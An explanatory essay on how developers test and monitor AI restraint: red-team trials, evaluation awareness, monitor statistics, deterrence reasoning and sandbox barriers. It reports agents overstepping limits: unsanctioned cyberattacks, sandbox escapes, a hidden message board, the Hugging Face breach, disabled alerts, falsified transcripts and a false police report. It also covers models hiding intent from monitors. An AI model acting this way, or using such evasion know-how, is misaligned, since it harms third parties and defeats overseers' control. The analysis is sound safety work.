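Testers therefore also need trials in which an attacker tries to make the system fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. They get a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that gave unsafe help in 1% of independent attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time. OpenAI used attackers that were not used in the model's training, which makes the test a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. A pass is still evidence of restraint only against attackers of roughly the same skill and persistence.

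### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Testers may be able to do better than the 3/n limit if they measure how close each trial came to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this with elicitation probabilities. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a model shows an unwanted behaviour in response to it. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method estimates how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases. In the researchers' data, the growth roughly followed

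*−log Q(n) = c · n⁻ᵏ*

where Q(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, and c and k are constants that testers estimate from a small sample.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 produces it 1% of the time. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −3 to −2, so its size has fallen by a third. Under the formula, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time. A model that looks safe on 1,000 queries could therefore fail fairly often on a few of the queries it receives later.

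When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but too rough to show, for example, that the failure rate is below one in a million. The method also forecasts only for more queries of the kind tested, so it cannot predict failures in uses the test left out.

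Developers can reduce that problem by building tests from past use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models in Codex, its coding tool. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then checked for misconduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

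This is better evidence about coding work at OpenAI than the planted-target test, because the tasks came from employees' actual work. But the monitor's flags may be wrong, and OpenAI cautions that outside customers use its models differently. The monitor also flagged Astra more than Sol for one type of conduct, searching for passwords and other credentials.

### When a model recognises the test

All these methods work only if a system behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

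Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that Apollo found statements of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given this awareness and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

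The rate was much lower in the simulation built from employees' tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. In the original conversations, it was 0.76%. OpenAI also showed a model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The effect on the statistics is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share w of the trials. Only n(1 − w) trials are then informative, and the limit after a clean record becomes

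*3 / (n(1 − w))*

If the system recognises half of 10,000 trials as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit rises to 3%, and if it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. Its written reasoning may greatly understate how many trials it recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that is aware of being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer when those tasks were included. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result in that simulation, though awareness that went unmentioned might.

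A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it concludes that nobody will be hurt. Testers can then overestimate how often it would cause harm in reality. Even so, developers should not dismiss these failures. OpenAI mentions real security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

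### Staying within scope: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's restraint in a new set of simulated cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Nobody asked the model to attack anything outside the exercise, and it could not reach any real system. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for the tests, so the results reflect the model's own restraint, not the finished product's.

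On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

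These results rank the two newer models in the opposite order from OpenAI's planted-target test, in which Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests offered a way to cheat on a hard security exercise. A developer who had run only one of them could have concluded that either model was more restrained, depending on the test.

Several things might explain the reversal. AISI's rates count only completed attacks, so Sol's lower figure could partly reflect failed attempts. The two tests also tempted the models in different ways. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the target to be simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about real situations. But AISI also found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in live tests of other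 models, so the general risk extends beyond simulations.

In an earlier set of runs that OpenAI describes, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A customer can therefore reduce this risk considerably by stating the limits of a task, but 0.4% is still a high rate for a serious attack if a system performs thousands of such tasks.

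OpenAI announced the same day that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also fallen short in how it reported its work to users.

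According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it could continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Persistence is an example of a tendency that is acceptable only within a range. A system with too little persistence leaves work unfinished, but training that corrects this can make the system so persistent that it ignores the limits of the task.

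OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a capable model because of its propensities. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which is a reason to repeat tests of restraint on every new version. Press reports did not name the evaluations, and without the names and scores, outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to another model.

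### The case that nobody can stage

Testers can safely let a system attack a simulated company, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this difficulty generalisation without room for mistakes, and in *Giving AIs safe motivations* he ranks it as the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives. He adds that it becomes harder if evaluators misjudge the behaviour they see, lack access to relevant data, or cannot understand the AI's internal reasoning, or if the AI works against their efforts.

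The usual reply is that evidence from lesser cases and from inside the model is still relevant to the decisive case. Carlsmith himself names two groups of tools, behavioural science and methods for understanding what happens inside a model.

How much a system's restraint in lesser cases proves depends on why it refrained. It may have an aversion to the act that would also hold at higher stakes, or it may have had little to gain or been likely to be caught, which may not be true in the decisive case. Testers can try to separate these explanations by varying the apparent gain and the apparent risk of detection. If the system refrains just as often when a staged attack appears to offer a large gain and no risk of detection, an aversion to the act becomes the more likely explanation.

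That evidence counts only if the system takes the staged opportunity for a real one. Carlsmith suggests that testers could separately measure how well the system tells fake opportunities from real ones, because this is a capability and they can test it in safe settings. But the system might turn out to be very good at it. A highly capable system could also know of opportunities that its testers never thought to stage.

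Evidence from inside a model could help where its behaviour is ambiguous. If researchers could find the part of the model's processing that represents being in a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model behaved differently. They could also look for signs that the model was weighing its chances of being caught. But researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's motives from its weights and activations, so this evidence can support a behavioural argument but not replace it.

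In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives need to produce safe behaviour only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. A developer can therefore make the inference easier by using option control to limit how many such situations arise. Carlsmith concedes that this leaves open how anyone can be sure that good behaviour will carry over the first time it matters. An AI with long-term goals might also find a harmful plan that its scruples do not rule out.

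The reply works well for harms that are limited and recoverable, such as deleted files or a single unauthorised purchase. Testers can stage close copies of these, and developers can correct a system that fails later. For a catastrophe, the reply gives reasons for confidence but no failure rate, because there are no real trials and the 3/n rule therefore gives no limit. Any figure compared with a threshold such as Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% must rest on a judgement about why the system refrained when less was at stake.

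## Monitoring restraint while a system is in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can monitor its work for misconduct. Monitoring covers far more cases than testing does, and some of them are real opportunities to cause harm. It also gives the operator a chance to step in. A clean record is strong evidence of restraint only if the monitor would have caught most violations, which is hard to establish for a system that might hide what it does.

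### What a monitor can see

Requests and answers are the easiest things to monitor. They show what help a system gave, and often what the user wanted it for. But many requests are ambiguous. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a blog post by a Harvard computer scientist, describes a hypothetical biology question that 90% of people ask for a good purpose and 10% for a bad one. A monitor that reads only the question cannot tell the two groups apart, but it may do better with more context. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's investigators combine evidence from several accounts when they look for misuse.

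If the system uses tools, the operator can also record the commands it runs, the files it changes and the network connections it makes. These records show what the system did, whatever it claims to have done, but they may not show why. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. Someone who saw only its actions might have thought it was avoiding detection.

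Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks done by coding agents. DeepMind attributed most of the flagged events to misunderstandings or excessive zeal. An agent that causes harm by mistake still fails a test of restraint, but its developer needs to know the cause to correct it.

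A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models about to cheat on a task often stated their intent openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the reasoning and flag the cheating.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to do the task. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* (2025), a research digest, describes an experiment in which Google researchers gave models hints and checked whether the models' reasoning accurately reflected how they used the hints. The reasoning was unfaithful in 14% to 19% of cases with simple hints, but never with hints that required several steps of computation. Complicated plans may therefore be harder for a model to hide than simple ones.

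According to Diario TI, a finding from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, suggests that reasoning which justifies an action can also mislead a monitor. In an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

The operator can also monitor the model's internal activations with a probe, a small classifier that learns which activation patterns tend to accompany misconduct. Activations can contain information the model never writes down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool that Anthropic built to translate activations into English. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the tool detected more than 5% of the time that the model recognized the test. In most of the evaluations, the model's written reasoning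 almost never mentioned this recognition.

These translations may be wrong. Anthropic trained the tool to produce descriptions from which a second program could reconstruct the activations, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. Probes can also be wrong, because they learn from examples and may miss misconduct that produces different activations.

### Stopping an act or reporting it

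A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect. It has to decide quickly, often before the purpose of the action is clear, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A reporting monitor lets the action go ahead and examines it afterwards. It can use the whole record, and it can flag weaker signs of trouble because a false alarm takes up only an investigator's time.

Windows on Theory argues that detection matters more than prevention against dangerous users. A user needs to defeat a refusal only once but must avoid detection on every query. If each query independently has a 10% chance of detection, a user who sends 30 has about a 4% chance of escaping notice. Detection loses this advantage when a single action does the damage, such as an agent deleting a company's only copy of a database.

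Detection also prevents harm only if someone responds in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November that prevents further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It cannot shorten the time people take to decide.

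Anthropic relies more on review after the fact. One of its models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Diario TI reports that the company discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic could still learn something about the model's propensities, but it could no longer prevent the false report.

Blocking safeguards reduce harm, but OpenAI notes that they also limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. If a classifier stops an agent from opening a file of passwords, for example, the operator learns that the agent tried to open the file, but not whether it would have used the passwords. An operator who wants to measure restraint should count the blocked attempt as a failure, even though no harm followed.

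### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are violations. Its monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. On an average day it produces:

- 9 true alarms (0.9 × 10)
- about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,990)
- 1 missed violation.

The monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary actions produces far more false alarms than true ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the operator needs 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine violations.

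Operators can reduce the number of alarms people must review by having a slower, more careful monitor check them first. If this second monitor forwards 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people receive eight or nine true alarms and about ten false ones a day. The share of violations caught falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second monitor dismisses some real violations and doesn't check those the first one missed. Operators therefore have reason to make the first monitor sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms.

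A day without a confirmed violation is weaker evidence than it would be with a perfect monitor. Let p be the share of actions that are violations and r the share of violations that the monitoring catches. Each action then leads to a detected violation with probability rp, so after n independent actions without a detection, the 3/n limit from testing applies to rp instead of p. The operator can be 95% confident that

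*p < 3/(rn)*

After 1,000,000 actions without a detection, the limit is 3.3 violations per million if r is 0.9 and 30 per million if r is 0.1.

The limit also depends on the monitor's coverage. If it checks a random share c of all actions, the limit becomes *3/(crn)*. Anthropic reviews a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, and Diario TI reports that this part included cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, even if r is 0.9, detecting no violations over 1,000,000 actions would be consistent with almost 1,700 violations. Google DeepMind has proposed judging monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect misconduct and its response time. Only coverage and detection affect the statistical limit, but response time determines how much harm a detected violation does.

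To estimate r, testers need known violations. They can replay recorded incidents, stage new ones, or have people check a sample of activity that the monitor did not flag. These methods work fairly well for careless or open misconduct but are weakest for deliberate concealment. The best-hidden violations are missing from the record of past incidents and may escape the people who check the sample. Testers can stage concealment, but only the kinds they or their tools can devise.

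A monitor's average catch rate can hide how poorly it detects concealed violations. Suppose a test set contains 950 open violations and 50 concealed ones, and the monitor catches 94% of the open ones and 10% of the concealed ones. Its overall catch rate is about 90%, but if it flags none of 1,000,000 actions in use, the upper limit on concealed violations is still 30 per million. A system that concealed all its violations could commit about nine times as many as the operator would infer from the average.

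Outside assessors have begun to examine this problem at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to its internal models and systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that Apollo will assess, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that reasoning is not detectable, r could be very low, and the absence of recorded attempts would be weak evidence that none occurred.

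### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI used to monitor mainly the internal use and reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. It expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring of all use with tools. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools.

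OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes that check the model's activations at every token. When they find something suspicious, a model reviews the conversation and the written reasoning, and an investigating agent then reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, the system also compares its findings with network logs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

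Monitoring may cover less in practice than intended. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the system in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems they found. It also acknowledged in October that, outside frontier training, alerts reached staff only during working hours.

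Monitoring is one of four layers of protection described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Security and isolation limit the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards check requests and actions and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring and response are meant to catch what the other layers miss. Alignment aims at restraint, while isolation and blocking make a system less able to cause harm in its surroundings. OpenAI relies on the layers to different degrees at each stage.

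| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A wide range of people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, when models have not finished their safety training. The company relies more on restraint once employees start using a model, because useful work requires access to the internet, internal messages and source code. A model has to pass tests of alignment and monitorability before it leaves isolation.

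### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. 日本時事新聞 cites OpenAI's example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that does not. OpenAI assesses monitorability during training and again before release.

Testers can do a basic measurement by running the monitor on records where they already know which actions are violations, and calculating the share it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Doing this with and without the model's written reasoning shows how much the reasoning helps. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one model's violations when it sees reasoning and actions, and 50% when it sees only actions. If the figures for the next model are 70% and 50%, the new model's reasoning helps the monitor less, while its actions are as easy to judge as before.

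Testers should fix the false alarm rate at a realistic level. In the earlier example, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary actions instead of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. It might catch more violations in a laboratory test but be useless to the people checking its alarms.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current traffic. OpenAI says that, in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into that company's systems. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the same incident, so the replay is better evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of it than that they would catch a new kind of incident.

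OpenAI found that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, and it says such models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. One response is to avoid training models to make their reasoning look good. When OpenAI penalised models for expressing an intention to cheat, most of the cheating continued, but the models learned to hide the intention. The penalty applied only to what they wrote, so a model could avoid being penalised by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. Anthropic says it does not train its models against a monitor that searches its training data for this kind of cheating.

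Developers may create the same pressure indirectly. OpenAI uses misconduct flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. This is sensible, but a developer that repeatedly keeps only the runs with few flags may select models whose misconduct the monitor misses.

Developers also add sources of information that are harder for a model to control, such as probes and network logs, and restrict access more tightly where monitoring is weak. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on the development of more capable models. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company wants the criteria for passing the first capability threshold to focus on whether models can still be monitored.

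### Conduct and disposition

Even a perfect monitor would show only how a system behaves while it is monitored. If the system refrains from causing harm, the record would be the same whether it is disposed to avoid the harm or expects to be caught. Windows on Theory quotes a maxim that integrity means doing the right thing "even when no one is watching". Monitoring cannot directly test for integrity in this sense, because it doesn't record what the system does when unwatched.

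Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they expect to be observed. The Decoder describes research by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misconduct became more common when researchers removed awareness of being tested from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added it. In a later OpenAI study, however, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. That result is reassuring about real use, but OpenAI could learn it only by observing that use, and the models may have expected to be observed there too.

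If the harms an AI system could cause are minor and reversible, its operator can reasonably rely on monitoring to deter them, whatever the system's motives. A shop loses no stock to customers who refrain from stealing only because of its cameras. Similarly, if an agent leaves files alone only because it would be caught deleting them, the files are safe for as long as the monitoring lasts, and an occasional lapse does little damage.

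The reply is weaker when a single success would be worth a great deal to the system. Suppose the system weighs its options as Carlsmith describes, and let q be its estimate of the chance of being caught, G its gain if it escapes notice and L its loss if it does not. Misconduct is then attractive when

*(1 − q)G > qL*

With q at 0.9, the gain from cheating has to exceed nine times the loss from being caught. Deterrence would probably prevent an agent from cheating on a routine task, but it might fail if the agent could copy its weights to an outside server, because success would free the agent from all monitoring. The system's estimate q also matters more for deterrence than the true catch rate r, because even a monitor that catches nearly everything won't deter a system that believes the monitor is switched off. Present models may not weigh gains and losses this precisely, and if they don't,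 the operator has even less reason to rely on deterrence.

An operator may also be tempted to monitor less after a good record, especially when monitoring takes a fifth as much computing as running the models. If the models behaved well because they were monitored, their behaviour could get worse when monitoring is cut. The operator could test this first by making a random part of the work appear unmonitored while still recording it. Worse behaviour in that part would show that deterrence mattered. If the models behaved equally well, that would be evidence of restraint, though a model that has read about companies' monitoring practices may expect hidden monitors there too.

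In a safety case, a system's behavior under monitoring mainly supports what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which depends on the measures around the system. It supports a trustworthiness argument only to the extent that the developer can show that the system would behave the same way without those measures.

### Where nobody can monitor

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how other people use them. A responsible company that runs its own copy can install probes and log tool use, which may protect it against an agent's mistakes, but someone who wants the model's help with a weapon will run it without monitoring.

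Stolen weights create the same problem without the developer's consent. Security staff may notice the theft, but they cannot see what the thief does with the model afterwards. A closed model's capabilities can also spread without its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that someone could train a second model on the first model's outputs, and that the second could learn advanced capabilities without the safeguards. The original developer's monitors might detect the collection of training data, but they do not cover the second model when it runs elsewhere.

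Some deployments are private for legitimate reasons. A hospital may run a model on its own computers to protect patients' records, and a phone may run a small model without sending anything to the developer. Windows on Theory suggests that models on users' own devices may be needed to protect privacy, and acknowledges that privacy and monitoring conflict. The hospital can still monitor its own staff and agents, but on a private phone the only person able to monitor the model may be the one misusing it.

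## The argument that incapacity is safer

Where nobody can monitor a system, its developer would like a kind of safety that does not depend on how the system behaves when it has the choice. Incapacity seems to offer this. The argument for preferring it has three premises:

1. A system that cannot cause a harm will not cause it, whatever its own motives or its users' aims.
2. Incapacity survives changes of instruction, owner and training.
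3. Incapacity is easier to verify than restraint.

All three are plausible for a weak model such as GPT-2, which is far from being able to help with a biological weapon. They are less plausible for the capable systems that developers most want to make safe.

### How much "cannot" rules out

If "cannot" is absolute, the first premise is true by definition. A pocket calculator will not leak a hospital's records, and we can know this without knowing what its owner intends. A claim of restraint, by contrast, depends on why the system refrains and whether that reason will continue to apply.

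Real AI systems are incapable of causing a harm only up to some level of effort. The premise therefore weakens to the claim that the system will not cause the harm unless someone exceeds that level. People's aims matter again, because they determine how hard people will try. Someone who is idly curious about toxins may give up after an hour, while a state weapons programme can keep going for years.

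The system may also supply some of the effort. A generally able model that lacks a body of knowledge might look it up or work it out from neighbouring subjects. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use biology information well when the researchers supplied it. Working out missing knowledge takes more ability than looking it up, and it is an open question how much of a missing subject a leading language model could rebuild by reasoning alone. Protein models regained some skill with viruses from measurements of other proteins, which hints that some rebuilding may be possible.

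Removed knowledge is probably harder for a model to reconstruct in biology than in cybersecurity. A model looking for a flaw in a program can run the program, see whether an attack works and try again. But it cannot work out by reasoning alone which of several laboratory protocols works in practice, because somebody has to do the experiments.

Roland and colleagues' GRAM method confines dangerous knowledge to removable modules. In the online discussion of their post about it, someone asked whether removal would still be useful once models can rederive whatever they lack. One person replied that it would, and gave the example of a user who has a model read a great deal of virology and derive instructions for a weapon from it. The developer of a closed model could monitor that material and intervene before the instructions appeared. The model would also have to process millions of tokens that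 a model trained on virology would not need.

Neither obstacle would stop a capable group with an open-weight model. The developer could not see what the group gave the model to read, and the extra computing would be a small part of the cost of a weapons project. But most people who might misuse a model have less patience and skill than such a group. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model that answered at once, but 900 would give up if the work took a week, and another 90 if it took six months. A safeguard that adds six months of work would then stop 990 of them. The ten who continue are probably the most dangerous, so expected harm falls by less than 99%, perhaps by much less, but the delay gives the authorities more time to notice them.

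### Missing skill and missing access

Whether incapacity survives a change depends on what the system lacks. A model that never learned virology still lacks that knowledge after a user writes a new prompt, a company buys the weights or a thief copies them. Further training can supply the knowledge, with the effort described earlier. Trained refusal is more fragile because a cleverly worded prompt may defeat it.

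If a model's only safeguard is that it lacks internet access, the safeguard fails as soon as someone copies the weights to a computer that is online. Training can also weaken the safeguard, even if the barrier is unchanged, because a model that gets better at finding security flaws may learn to get through it. OpenAI discovered this in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 of how well the company's models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off the finished product's safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on containment for safety. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But they could all reach a shared internal service for installing software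 packages, and that service had its own connection to the internet.

Both barriers had already failed during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service in May, at first to ask for a file they needed for a task but could not reach. By 26 May, some had used the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before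 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of information about the test.

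Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Others gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

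Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They assumed that the scorer would also check their method, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

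METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days at the company. They read more than a thousand very long transcripts with the help of AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

The incident is strong evidence against treating a lack of access as a lasting incapacity. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. They also did things together that METR thinks none could have done alone. A test of a single agent would have missed this, so anyone claiming incapacity has to specify how many copies of a system will run and whether they could find a way to communicate.

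Restraint did little better. A few agents called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which they compromised infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the models' restraint depended heavily on their setup, and that the original setup did little to encourage it.

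### Rebuilding the barriers

OpenAI responded by removing more of its models' access. In August, it announced stronger isolation for code that models write, and network controls designed so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet. It also removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that the company replaced this access with an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without touching a live site.

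This barrier also failed in the incident of 20 September described earlier, when an error in the network's configuration let a model out. OpenAI paused frontier training and set teams of agents, running on its best models for cybersecurity, to attack the barriers. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines, and others found hidden ways to communicate between separate tasks. OpenAI had kept a few limited connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

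OpenAI strengthened the barriers and resumed training on 1 October. In a 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. It now includes attacks of this kind in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

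That claim is more careful than "the models cannot get out". It allows for escape routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice, so it relies partly on someone responding in time. It also assumes that the attacking agents were at least as good at escaping as the models inside. This may stop being true, because a model in training can overtake the models that tested its barriers. OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. TechCentral.ie adds that complete isolation is not feasible for now, since some monitoring and testing require outside connections.

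Even so, the October barriers are much better than the July ones. OpenAI attacked them with far more effort than an ordinary security review, and it can do so again with each new model. A developer who relies on a model lacking access has to keep testing the barriers for as long as its models improve. A developer who relies on a model lacking knowledge of, say, virology also has to repeat its checks, but the model is not constantly probing for ways to learn it.

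### Two claims that no test can complete

To verify incapacity, testers have to show that no reasonable effort can get the AI to cause the harm, while verifying restraint requires showing that no situation would lead it to do so. Both claims cover more cases than anyone can test, and a single counterexample refutes either one.

Incapacity has an advantage over restraint in testing because attempts to get a model to perform a task can be ranked by effort. If a model fails after experts have fine-tuned it on good data and given it the best tools, it will probably also fail for an amateur with a prompt, so one demanding test covers many easier ones. The situations used to test restraint cannot be ranked this way, so no single test can stand in for all the others. A model may pass up a large reward for misconduct in one test and misbehave for a small one in another. GPT-6 Astra, for instance,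 passed OpenAI's planted-target test but carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations.

People who test for incapacity can also judge how far a system's score is from the level considered dangerous. An unbroken record of good behaviour gives no comparable margin for untested situations.

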